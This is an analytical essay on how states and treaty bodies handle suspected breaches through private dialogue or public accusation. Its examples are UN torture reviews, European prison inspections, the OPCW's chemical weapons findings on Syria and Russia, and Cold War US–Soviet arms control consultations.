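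Strong ties also make governments hesitate to shame each other. As Terman told the University of Chicago, shaming is most common where it is least likely to help, because governments risk little by condemning a rival. For this reason alone, a record of public accusations will contain many failures. Those failures don't show that shaming would have failed in the cases where governments preferred to stay silent.

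Keen accepts much of Terman's argument but warns that quiet engagement can turn into complicity. During a famine in Sudan in the late 1980s, foreign governments' reluctance to shame the authorities did serious harm. Public exposure later helped end the famine and improved aid workers' access. Sudan then moved away from the West and closer to Middle Eastern states, which left Western governments with less influence. In Sri Lanka in 2009, the army was attacking both Tamil rebels and civilians, and the government used Western criticism to rally support at home. Keen nevertheless thinks foreign governments missed major opportunities to press it over "safe zones" that were plainly unsafe. In emergencies like these, a long-term loss of influence may be worth accepting if publicity saves lives.

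Local groups can help judge whether publicity will do more harm than good, and foreign campaigners have to get their facts right. In 2002 a Nigerian court sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning for adultery. International campaigners spread inaccurate information about the case and relied on stereotypes of Muslims and Nigerians. Opponents then accused Nigerian activists of helping foreigners smear the country, and retaliated against the activists, who asked for the international pressure to stop. Murdie and Davis found that local groups strengthen a campaign, but foreign campaigners still need to ask those groups before going ahead.

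The effect of shaming also depends on what the accused state has already done. In Tingley and Tomz's experiments, shaming was more effective against a country that had partly kept its climate commitments than against one that had done nothing. A government that has made some effort has presumably accepted the aim, so critics can hold it to its own policy. It can also point to that effort in its defence, and Tingley and Tomz found that partly compliant governments could reduce the effect of shaming by answering their critics.

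Finally, a government is more likely to give way if it can do so without appearing to. Uganda's constitutional court struck down the 2014 law because parliament had lacked a quorum when it voted. Many people believed Museveni controlled the court, and the ruling allowed him to drop the law without openly yielding to foreign donors. But Uganda passed another such law in 2023.

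## Private dialogue over human rights: state reports and prison visits

Human rights treaties also offer a less hostile way of raising abuses than public accusation. Each party reports regularly to a committee of independent experts, which questions its officials and recommends changes. The best evidence that this helps comes from the UN Convention against Torture, but most of the dialogue under that treaty is public. The work of the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture, which inspects prisons and police stations, is closer to the private dialogue that the managerial school's followers have in mind. The committee reports to governments in confidence and can make a public statement if they refuse to cooperate.

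### What changed after repeated reviews

A state that joins the UN Convention against Torture must submit its first report within a year and another at least every four years. In these reports, states describe their own compliance, but they can also admit violations. The UN Committee against Torture compares each report with accounts from campaign groups and UN investigators, discusses it with the state's officials, and publishes recommendations.

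Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, studied 154 parties between 1988 and 2014. They compared the number of reviews each state had completed with a score for how well it protected people from torture, unlawful killing, disappearance and arbitrary detention. A score of zero is the average for all countries and years, and one point is one standard deviation. The score adjusts for changes in how strictly monitors judge governments, because stricter monitoring could hide a real improvement.

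States that submit to reviews may already be improving for other reasons. To reduce this problem, Creamer and Simmons estimated each state's chance of a review in each year from its wealth, institutions, past rights record and similar factors. They then gave more weight to states that were reviewed when a review was unlikely, or not reviewed when one was likely. In the simplest version of this method, a reviewed state that had an 80 percent chance of review counts as 1.25 states (1 ÷ 0.8), while one that had a 20 percent chance counts as five. The weighting makes reviewed and unreviewed states more alike in the factors the researchers measured, but it cannot correct for unmeasured ones, such as a new minister's determination to stop torture.

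With each additional review, a state's score was on average 0.235 points higher two years later. The estimated effect of a single review, considered apart from the state's earlier ones, was smaller (0.150) and barely distinguishable from zero. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when President Néstor Kirchner was removing authoritarian officers from the army and police. Ukraine's rose by 0.185 after the Orange Revolution.

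One more round of reporting and questioning seems unlikely to do nearly as much as a purge of the police, so unmeasured differences between states are a serious concern. Creamer and Simmons calculated that the result would no longer be statistically significant at the 5 percent level if such differences had raised the reviewed states' scores by more than about 0.1 points, which is less than half the estimated effect. However, the states that never reported started with better scores than the others and later fell behind those that did, so the reviews did not simply attract the best performers.

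### Whether the reports became more candid

In earlier work, Creamer and Simmons judged the quality of reports partly by whether a state identified its own shortcomings and responded to the committee's concerns. Autocracies were about as likely to report as democracies but often whitewashed their records. New democracies reported less often, but their reports were exceptionally good. The two scholars suggest that these governments wait to report until they are ready for the political consequences.

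They also found that a state's reports became more responsive as it went through more reviews. This is the closest their work comes to showing that dialogue makes states more candid. But a government may answer every question only because it has learned what the committee wants to read, and its report can still omit abuses at the country's worst police station.

Creamer and Simmons argue that a review can help even when the state's report is evasive, because it gives others an occasion to correct the report. Their main result therefore does not depend on candour. Many states report late or not at all. By the end of 2017, 25 of the convention's 162 parties had not submitted their first report, and another 37 had at least one later report overdue. The committee has begun to review some states that have never reported, which makes not reporting less useful to them.

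### Why a public review might help

Creamer and Simmons think reviews work largely by informing people inside the country. Campaign groups can send the committee "shadow reports" that challenge the government's account. For the 49 reviews between 2007 and 2014, the committee typically received more than five per state, and in most years local organizations sent more than international ones. Local groups were much more reluctant to write about governments that tortured systematically, presumably because doing so was dangerous.

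The reviews also reached newspapers and parliaments. In Venezuela, the press had almost ignored the committee until 2014, when leading papers published 25 articles about the country's review. In 2009 the committee told Chile to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention. Within months, President Michelle Bachelet introduced a bill that she said was meant to comply, but it never left the lower house. Deputies introduced another bill in 2014, and Congress eventually passed it after dropping an article that would have ruled out amnesties, pardons and statutes of limitations for torture. The recommendation clearly influenced the debate, though a better legal definition does not by itself prevent torture.

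Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, consider three other mechanisms. Officials may come to share the committee's standards after discussing them repeatedly. Ministries may learn how to collect data and carry out the treaty, the kind of help the managerial school recommends. Courts may use the committee's interpretations in their rulings.

Officials could learn from a committee in private, but local campaigners could use only reports that were made public. The statistical result therefore supports regular dialogue much more than secrecy. In this dialogue, unlike in most shaming, the critics are independent experts, every party must report, and the committee acknowledges progress. These differences might explain why the results look better than those for public criticism in Hafner-Burton's study, but the two studies also used different measures of abuse.

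### Confidential reports after prison visits

The European committee inspects prisons itself instead of waiting for states to report on them. It is a body of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, and its convention entitles it to visit any place where a public authority holds people against their will. The committee announces which countries will receive a routine visit in the coming year, but it need not give the government the date or the list of places in advance. It can also make extra visits at short notice. A police station may therefore have no warning, whereas the Soviet biological institutes had months to prepare for their visitors. During visits, delegates talk to prisoners in private and examine custody and medical records.

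According to The Brussels Times' *New Council of Europe report calls for improving prison conditions*, the committee made a record 22 country visits in 2025 and inspected 74 prisons and 69 police stations. After each visit, it sends the government a confidential report. The state can ask the committee to publish the report with the state's comments, and some states have agreed in advance to have every report published.

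Most states choose to publish. The Council of Europe's *Preventing torture in Europe* (2025) counts 544 visits and 486 published reports by 14 April 2025, or about 89 percent. This is only a rough guide to how many states agree to publication, because the newest reports had not yet had time to appear. For most states, confidentiality therefore gives them some months to read the criticism and prepare an answer. Russia, by contrast, kept most of its reports secret.

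Under the convention, as quoted in the Council of Europe's *Public statements*, the committee may override a government's silence and make a public statement only if the state "fails to co-operate or refuses to improve the situation". The state must first have a chance to give its views, and two-thirds of the committee's members must agree. A government can therefore admit that its police torture people and still avoid a statement if it begins to deal with the problem. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the rule penalises candour less than obstruction, though the committee usually has its own evidence by then. Confidentiality here mainly helps inspectors gain a government's cooperation, which matters more to them than a confession.

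The Council's list contains eleven public statements from 1992 to 2024, or about one for every fifty visits. Four concern Russia (2001, 2003, 2007 and 2019), two Turkey (1992 and 1996) and two Bulgaria (2015 and 2021). Greece (2011), Belgium (2017) and Azerbaijan (2024) have one each. Civic Solidarity's *Anti-torture Committee (CPT) issues public statement on Azerbaijan* describes the 2024 statement, which the committee made after Azerbaijan's "outright refusal" to cooperate. Three of the six states received more than one statement, so the first had evidently not solved the problem.

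### Turkey and Russia after the committee named them

The committee published its first statement on Turkey in December 1992, after three visits. It said that torture in police custody was still widespread, and that its delegates had found equipment at police headquarters in Ankara and Diyarbakır that matched prisoners' accounts. Four years later it issued a second statement, after finding a device adapted for electric shocks at the Istanbul headquarters.

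In March 1997, only three months after the committee's second statement, Turkey cut the maximum time police could hold security suspects in the provinces under emergency rule from thirty days to ten. From 1999 it also let the committee publish its reports. But Turkey was under other pressure too. In December 1996 the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that Turkish police had tortured a detainee and held him too long without bringing him before a judge. In 1999 the European Union accepted Turkey as a candidate for membership, which gave it another strong reason to reform. The committee had supplied much of the evidence, but it is unclear whether its statements sped up the changes.

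Russia had no comparable prospect of joining the EU. The committee first named Russia in a 2001 statement about Chechnya, where Russia was fighting separatists. Russia had refused to investigate properly how its forces treated prisoners at the Chernokozovo detention centre there in the winter of 1999–2000. In statements in 2003 and 2007, the committee again described torture in Chechnya and poor investigations. According to Prison Insider's *Russia*, the committee urged the authorities in a later statement to stop ill-treatment by law enforcement officials in Chechnya and elsewhere in the North Caucasus, and to investigate effectively. The committee was still making much the same demands in 2019.

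The visits continued after Russia was publicly named. The Council of Europe's *CPT visits* records a two-week visit in September and October 2021. Norwegian whalers had kept quiet about Soviet cheating because they feared the Soviet Union would withdraw from its agreements, but Russia stayed in the torture-prevention convention after four public statements. Its withdrawal took effect on 1 November 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). By then the Council had expelled Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, which is a likelier reason for the withdrawal than a statement made seven years earlier.

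Publicity may work better when the demand is narrow, as it was in Belgium. The committee publicly named Belgium in 2017 because strikes by prison staff had repeatedly left prisoners without basic services, and in 2019 Belgium passed a law requiring a minimum service during strikes. But the Council of Europe's *Deteriorating prison conditions in Belgium risk exposing people to inhuman treatment* (2026) reports that overcrowding, violence and services have worsened. Parliament could not reduce overcrowding as easily as it could require staff to work during a strike.

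The committee can't fine a state or cut off its aid, so a statement's effect depends on how others react. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has promised to respond appropriately to these statements and to pay more attention to the committee's reports. Such attention may embarrass a government that values its standing in Europe, but Russia was willing to lose its membership in the Council.

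### The Red Cross rule

The International Committee of the Red Cross keeps its findings confidential for longer. It visits prisoners of war and other detainees and normally reports only to the authorities that hold them. The Geneva Conventions entitle it to see prisoners of war, but in a civil war it can only offer its services. Governments and armed groups are more likely to let it in if they trust it not to publish what it finds.

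The policy of the International Committee of the Red Cross allows it to condemn a party publicly only when four conditions hold. The violations must be major and either repeated or likely to recur. Its staff must have witnessed them, or reliable sources must have established what happened. Confidential approaches must have failed. Publicity must also be in the interest of the people affected. The European Convention for the Prevention of Torture does not include this last condition, although members of the committee it created can consider it when they vote on whether to make a public statement. The condition matters a great deal to prisoners whose guards might punish them for a published complaint.

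Access to a prison does not guarantee that private protests will work. Red Cross delegates visited Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq in October 2003 and complained to the American military, but soldiers went on abusing prisoners there in the following weeks. The US Army opened a criminal investigation in January 2004, after a soldier handed over photographs of the abuse. The public did not see the photographs until more than three months later, so publicity did not prompt the investigation. The Army apparently acted because the evidence was hard to deny, though commanders may also have realized that the photographs could leak.

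### Whether governments respond to the threat of publicity

The European committee rarely issues public statements but, as with other rare penalties, their rarity doesn't show whether governments fear them. The repeated statements on Russia are not a fair test of the threat either, because only the most resistant states reach that stage. A threat that failed to persuade Russia might still persuade a government that cares more about its reputation.

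The committee's confidential files could help show whether the threat of a public statement influences governments. The committee must let a state respond before it issues a statement, so for a time the government knows that publication is likely but nothing has appeared. If governments that had ignored a recommendation for years often acted during this period, the threat probably influenced them. If most had already acted after the first confidential report, the threat would look less important, although they would have known from the start that the committee could go public. Researchers would need to include cases in which the committee considered a statement and then dropped it, because the published list omits the cases in which the threat succeeded.

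Researchers could test whether privacy makes governments more candid by studying states that have agreed to automatic publication. They could compare a government's written replies before and after it agreed, and measure the share of incidents recorded by inspectors that it admitted. A fall in that share would suggest that privacy had made the government more candid. The number of admissions would be a less reliable measure, because a government might agree to publication because it had reduced abuse and had less to admit. The comparison should include only incidents for which the committee had medical or other independent evidence.

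## Chemical weapons: confidential declarations and public attribution

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Parties declare their weapons and relevant chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks the declarations and keeps much of what it learns confidential. Since 2018 the OPCW has also been able to publicly name those responsible for certain chemical attacks. It used both procedures on Syria under Bashar al-Assad. Assad fell in December 2024, and his successors have since opened his sites and archives, so we can now compare what Syria declared with some of what it had.

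### What the OPCW keeps secret

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, so inspectors have to enter commercial factories as well as military bases. Companies worry that competitors will learn their processes, and governments worry about revealing defence secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General, who heads the organization, thinks its release could harm that state or the treaty. The OPCW (2017) divides such information into three grades in its confidentiality policy.

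| Grade | Effect of unauthorized disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudicial to a state, a company or the treaty | General reports on inspections, routine letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished production methods, inspection reports, plans for coming inspections |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, site plans, process diagrams, customer lists |

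The state that files a declaration chooses which of the three grades it gets, and the OPCW cannot change the grade later without that state's written consent. Inspectors may read the most sensitive papers at the site but not take them away, and they must not record things they learn by accident that don't bear on compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. Nuclear inspectors work under comparable rules.

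These rules protect a state's declarations from the public and commercial competitors much more than from other governments. The OPCW routinely sends every party the others' declarations, so a rival that has joined the treaty can read them. The policy also forbids states to use confidentiality to conceal a breach, but this is difficult to enforce when a state leaves the concealed item out of its declaration.

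A finding that someone used a chemical weapon relies mostly on evidence other than confidential declarations. Investigators test soil, bomb fragments and victims' blood, and they interview witnesses and doctors. They can usually publish the result without revealing how a factory works, although they may have to hide the names of witnesses. But information from the confidential process can also help to identify the attacker. In 2017 investigators compared sarin, a nerve agent, from an attack in Syria with an ingredient that the OPCW had sampled from Syria's declared stock. The chemical impurities matched, which suggested that the attackers had made their sarin with material from the government's stock. A government that foresees such a comparison has another reason to leave things out of its declaration.

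### Syria joins the treaty under threat

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, an area on the edge of Damascus. They killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026), though other counts are lower. The United States blamed Assad's government and threatened airstrikes. Russia then arranged for Syria to give up its chemical weapons instead, and Syria joined the Convention within weeks. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and other states helped remove and destroy them. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

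No later step changed Syrian conduct as much. Publicity played a part, since the attack had caused worldwide outrage, but Assad continued to deny responsibility. The threat of bombing, along with private bargaining between Washington and Moscow, better explains why he gave up the stock.

Syria did not give up all of its chemical weapons. In 2014 the OPCW formed a team to question Syrian officials about gaps in the country's declaration. The meetings were closed and the details classified. Syria amended the declaration more than a dozen times, sometimes after samples had contradicted it. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors have raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved seven. The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared, or whose fate the OPCW could not verify.

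The OPCW openly disclosed that these gaps existed while the consultations continued. It reported every month to its Executive Council, a smaller body of member governments, and to the UN Security Council that it could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete. Outsiders could therefore follow the dispute for years without learning which weapons the inspectors thought were missing or where they might be.

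### From the joint investigation to the 2018 vote

The attacks resumed in 2014, often with chlorine, which Syria could legally keep for purifying water. An OPCW fact-finding mission could establish whether someone had used a toxic chemical, but it had no mandate to say who. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team of UN and OPCW investigators, to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent. In October 2017 they blamed the government for the sarin attack that April on the town of Khan Shaykhun, which killed more than 80 people.

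Russia, Assad's ally, rejected the investigators' methods and vetoed several resolutions to extend their mandate, which ended that November. The OPCW could still confirm that attacks had taken place. In June 2018, for example, its mission reported that someone had very likely used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah, in western Syria, in March 2017. But Russian vetoes blocked attempts to set up a new investigation to assign blame, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, called this a "major gap".

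Britain took the question to the OPCW's members, where no state has a veto. A British government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) explains that the special session in June 2018 was the first held at a party's request since 2002. Britain cited the use of chemical weapons in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and Britain itself. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, records that members rejected all five proposed amendments and then voted 82 to 24 for the British proposal, with 26 abstentions. The proposal needed a two-thirds majority, according to al-bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018), and it received 77 percent of the votes cast for or against.

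The decision required the OPCW to identify the attackers in Syrian cases where it had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and on which the joint mechanism had not reported. Outside Syria, the OPCW can help identify an attacker only if the state where the attack took place asks, so a government that poisons someone at home can avoid attribution by not asking.

### The attribution reports and the suspension

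The new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. In later reports, it blamed the air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018, and the Islamic State for an attack with mustard agent in 2015. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The team could not visit the sites because Syria refused to cooperate.

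The first report also settled whether Syria had declared all its chemical weapons, which six years of closed consultations had left open. Syria should have had no sarin by 2017, so the Executive Council reasoned that the attacks showed it had failed to declare and destroy all its weapons, according to the security news site HSToday. Inspectors could have missed this even if they had visited every declared site.

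In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare the weapons it still held, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria completed none of these measures. In April 2021 the parties suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, the first time they had done this to a member. The decision passed by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

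These public steps had little visible effect on Assad's government. In 2016 the joint investigators blamed it for chlorine attacks, but it later attacked Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base days after that attack, and the investigators blamed the government for it six months later. The Syrian air force still went on to attack Saraqib and Douma. After Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed several sites linked to the chemical programme. Reported attacks then became rare, although the United States accused Syria of using chlorine again in 2019.

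The OPCW's attribution reports can't explain this decline, because the first appeared two years after the Douma attack. The airstrikes might explain it, but the Syrian army had by then recaptured Douma and the other rebel areas around Damascus, so it also had less use for chemical weapons.

The suspension was a weak incentive to confess. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls it largely symbolic, and Syria had been losing the important votes anyway. To recover its rights, Syria would have had to reveal weapons whose existence could help convict its leaders of war crimes. In the terms of Kaplow and Shavell's model, R was very large, and the parties had already imposed most of the diplomatic part of D. Syria also began refusing a visa to one of the experts on the declaration team, and consultations stalled. The consultations had settled little, so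 not much was lost, but this is an example of how a public penalty can reduce access.

### What Syria's new government disclosed

The new government, under Ahmed al-Sharaa, a former insurgent, has let OPCW teams visit suspected sites since March 2025. Syria declared 26 locations when it joined the OPCW, which suspects about 100 more (AP, 2026). By late May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 sites and thought Syria should perhaps have declared at least four of them. Barrels buried at one site contained chemical warfare agents.

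That month inspectors also found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets. Arab 48's *سورية* (2026) reports a fuller count from Syria's mission to the OPCW, which listed 54 bombs like those dropped on Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 ground-launched munitions like those fired at Ghouta in 2013. The mission also listed ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. The bombs support the OPCW's finding on Ltamenah, which investigators had reached without entering the country. But the comparison came from a government with a strong motive to incriminate Assad, and the OPCW was still analysing some of the material. The captured documents may prove more useful, since they could show who ordered and stored the weapons. By October Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages.

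In June the government corrected the declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. It was reporting a previous government's breach, much as Yeltsin did when he admitted to Soviet biological weapons. The new leaders did not have to protect the people responsible, and were holding 18 suspects, including senior officers, for trial. They also had a good deal to gain. AP (2026) reports that the Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July, a day after the United States said it would stop listing Syria as a sponsor of terrorism.

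To restore these rights, the parties had to relax their conditions. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete all three measures first, but in November 2025 the parties allowed the Council to take partial progress into account. In late May 2026 the OPCW recorded that Syria had completed none of the measures. Without the relaxed conditions, the parties would have kept penalizing the new government for what its predecessor had concealed, even though the new government was confessing. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, notes that the Council restored the rights by consensus and on the same day approved arrangements for verifying storage and destruction.

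In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first time since 2014 that they had done so for declared chemical weapons in Syria. In early November they identified equipment that had probably served to make or use such weapons. On 26 November Syria's state news agency reported that the government had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

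Nobody yet knows how much Assad's government hid. The new government's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, has said that Assad's government concealed or destroyed records and that landmines make some sites dangerous. Evidence has also gone missing under the new government. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after the site had been reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. France warned the Security Council in June that the finds were only starting to show the extent of the programme, according to UN News' *Syria*.

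### The poisonings of Skripal and Navalny

The OPCW named the culprit in Syria, but after two poisonings that Western governments blamed on Russia, it identified only the chemical. In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which the Soviet Union had developed. Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that Russia had until the end of the next day to explain whether it had attacked Skripal or had lost control of the agent. A public ultimatum of about a day hardly tested what private questions might have achieved. Russia denied involvement and gave no such explanation. Britain then publicly held Russia responsible, and more than twenty countries joined it in expelling about 150 Russian diplomats.

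At Britain's request, OPCW experts collected their own samples and confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. The published summary did not name the chemical, but the confidential report did. Britain asked the OPCW to share that report with all parties, so Russia received details that the public did not. The accusation against Russia rested on British intelligence and, later, on a police investigation that led prosecutors to charge men whom Britain identified as Russian intelligence officers. The US State Department (2019) also named Russia as the user. A neutral laboratory could therefore identify the poison while the governments that accused Russia remained responsible for that accusation.

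The case also cast doubt on Russia's declaration. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that it had destroyed them all. If Russia made the Salisbury poison, it had kept a capability it did not declare. In 2019 the parties, including Russia, agreed to add Novichok agents to the list of chemicals under the treaty's strictest controls. Using any poison as a weapon was already illegal, but the change made clear that states had to declare these agents.

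In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. After he was transferred to Berlin, a German military laboratory identified a Novichok agent, and laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed the finding. The OPCW took its own samples and found a substance that was similar to those on the new list but not itself listed. Nobody had asked the OPCW to identify the poisoner, and under the 2018 decision only Russia could have made that request.

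In October 2021, 45 states used a Convention procedure that lets parties question one another and expects an answer within ten days. They asked Russia what it had done to investigate the poisoning of Navalny, and made their questions public. Russia responded with questions of its own. Navalny's poisoning suggests that being blamed for Salisbury did not deter the Russian government, if it was responsible for both. But we don't know whether the expulsions led it to abandon other attacks.

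### Accusations over Ukraine

The Convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Ukraine has repeatedly accused Russian forces of dropping tear gas grenades from drones to drive soldiers out of their trenches and into the open, where they are easier to shoot. In May 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent that armies used in the First World War. Russia denied this and has made similar accusations against Ukraine. The OPCW said that month that neither side had sufficiently substantiated its claims.

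Ukraine then asked for technical help. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas. Ukraine had collected the samples, and the OPCW checked Ukraine's handling of them. The OPCW did not identify who had dropped the grenade, because the request did not cover attribution. The finding fits the accusation against Russia, since Ukrainian soldiers are unlikely to have gassed their own trench, but inspectors did not choose the site.

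In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian use of tear gas and chloropicrin was widespread and increasing. If they are right, the American accusation a year earlier did not stop it. Because each side accuses the other, the OPCW's laboratory findings are unusually valuable. But the OPCW has to gather evidence near a front line, with help from the governments whose claims it is checking.

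### The charge of politicization

Russia predicted in 2018 that attribution would harm the OPCW by "politicising" it and deepening its divisions (Russian Embassy in Nepal, *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions*, 2018). The divisions became more visible that November, when an attempt to curb the new power failed by 82 votes to 30 and the members held their first ever vote on the budget, which they normally adopt by consensus (Reuters, 2018). The parties then failed to agree on a final document because of disputes over Syria and attribution (Sanders-Zakre, *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, 2018). These divisions are a concern for the OPCW because it needs governments to admit its inspectors.

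But many of these divisions came from the attacks and from Russia's protection of Assad, and would have existed without the new power. Russia had ended the joint mechanism before the OPCW could attribute anything. The attribution team has also blamed the Islamic State, so it did not investigate only Assad's government, though almost all its findings were against that government. And in 2026 the Council reached consensus on Syria. That June, Russia still told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", although inspectors were by then finding the kind of weapons they had suspected for years.

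Supporters of attribution reply that the closed consultations had protected a false declaration. Finds since 2025 show that the declaration was false, and Syria could present its omissions as technical questions as long as talks continued. The parties did not penalize Syria for them until 2021. But the OPCW had publicly doubted the declaration all along, so governments could read about its doubts and chose not to impose a penalty sooner. Attribution did not correct the declaration either, and it stayed false until Assad fell.

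Attribution did more to inform other states than to change Syria's behaviour. They learned in 2020, rather than in 2026, that Syria must have kept sarin or the means to make it. The confidential declaration process contributed to that finding, because inspectors had sampled the declared stock under its rules. The damage to consensus in The Hague was a real drawback, but attribution gave states knowledge that another six years of consultations would probably not have supplied.

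The Convention also gives the parties a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which none of them has ever requested. Any party can demand that inspectors go at short notice to a suspected site that another state has not declared. A government that requested one in Syria would have had to reveal where it thought the weapons were, which would have given Assad a chance to move them. If inspectors had then found the site empty, his denials would have become more believable. Inspection was also dangerous during the war, and gunmen had already attacked OPCW teams in Syria in 2014. These objections are serious, but because they deterred the parties from requesting an inspection, the OPCW spent a decade asking Syrian officials about weapons that its inspectors might have found at the suspected sites.

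## US–Russian arms control: from private commissions to public accusation

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their nuclear forces in 1972. Neither would let the other's inspectors into its missile bases, so each monitored the other with satellites and other intelligence methods. Accusing the other side of a breach could therefore reveal how much the accuser knew. At first, both countries raised their suspicions in a private commission. From 1984, the US government also published its accusations.

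### A commission that met in private

The ABM Treaty provided for a Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), in which an American and a Soviet commissioner would discuss suspected breaches. The SCC also handled the companion agreement on offensive missiles, and the two agreements together are known as SALT I. The commissioners met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. The SCC's regulations kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

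Two American commissioners defended this rule at a secret Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, since declassified as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Robert Buchheim thought privacy had made the discussions "rather candid and direct" by international standards. His predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, said privacy let the two sides clear up ambiguous situations before outsiders called them violations. He added that the rule bound only the commission, so either government could still publish the results. Both men had led the American side of the commission and had reason to think well of it, but we can check some of their claims against later satellite observations.

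By 1979 the United States had raised eight questions and the Soviet Union at least five. A State Department review published that July describes how several of them ended. American intelligence suspected that the Soviet Union was testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, which the ABM Treaty forbade. The Soviet Union denied it, but the tests stopped soon after the United States complained. The United States also asked about new silos that might have held missiles. Soviet officials said the silos were launch-control posts, and American analysts later agreed. The Soviet Union objected to shelters over American missile silos, which could have hidden work from its satellites, and the United States made the shelters smaller.

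In early 1976 the Soviet Union even reported a breach of its own. It had to dismantle old missile launchers as new ones on submarines replaced them, and it had fallen behind. American officials had noticed, but before they could complain, the Soviet side admitted missing the deadline for 41 launchers. It promised to finish by 1 June and agreed not to begin sea trials of more submarines with replacement launchers until then. It kept both promises. This is close to what the managerial school would predict, although the old launchers were in plain view of American satellites, so detection was almost certain, and admitting a delay of a few months did Moscow little harm.

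The commission was less useful when the two sides had never agreed on a rule. SALT I restricted "heavy" missiles, but the United States had defined the word in a unilateral statement that the Soviet Union did not accept. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced, and kept it in place. Graybeal told the senators that such unilateral statements were not binding on anyone.

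Critics of the commission had cases like this in mind. The Carter administration said that each Soviet activity the United States complained about had either stopped or turned out to have an innocent explanation. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under President Reagan, replied that Carter's officials had settled disputes by accepting the violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Perle was partly right about the SS-19, but his charge doesn't fit the radar tests that stopped or the launchers the Soviet Union dismantled.

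Confidentiality could keep American intelligence out of the newspapers, but an American who explained in Geneva how he knew about a radar test would still have told the Soviet Union, the government he most wanted to keep guessing. Graybeal thought Soviet uncertainty about what the United States could see was one of the best deterrents to cheating. He knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had stopped the United States from raising a question, but that need largely determined how American officials raised one, and an intelligence officer on the delegation advised them.

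The privacy was also imperfect. The press was already speculating about the first American complaints, according to a briefing paper by Kissinger (1975) in *Meeting of the National Security Council*. One Soviet complaint was about the privacy of the commission.

### The annual compliance reports

Reagan's officials distrusted the commission, and some wanted to abolish it. Perle called it a technical forum for ambiguities and said the problem was violations. Reagan sent Congress a first public report on Soviet breaches in January 1984, and Moscow replied within days with a list of American breaches. That autumn, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, the White House released a summary of an advisory panel's findings after pressure from conservative Republican senators. The panel accused the Soviet Union of materially breaching half of the 26 arms agreements it had joined.

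The reports therefore had an audience in Washington as well as in Moscow, and officials disagreed about how to respond to them. The Pentagon wanted the United States to commit "offsetting violations", while the arms control agency wanted Moscow to resolve old charges before signing anything new. The agency's director conceded that Soviet non-compliance had not yet harmed American security. In *Arms Control Discourse*, Everard argues that the public accusations also made useful discussion in the SCC harder. That is plausible, but the commission met throughout, and the administration had little faith in it anyway.

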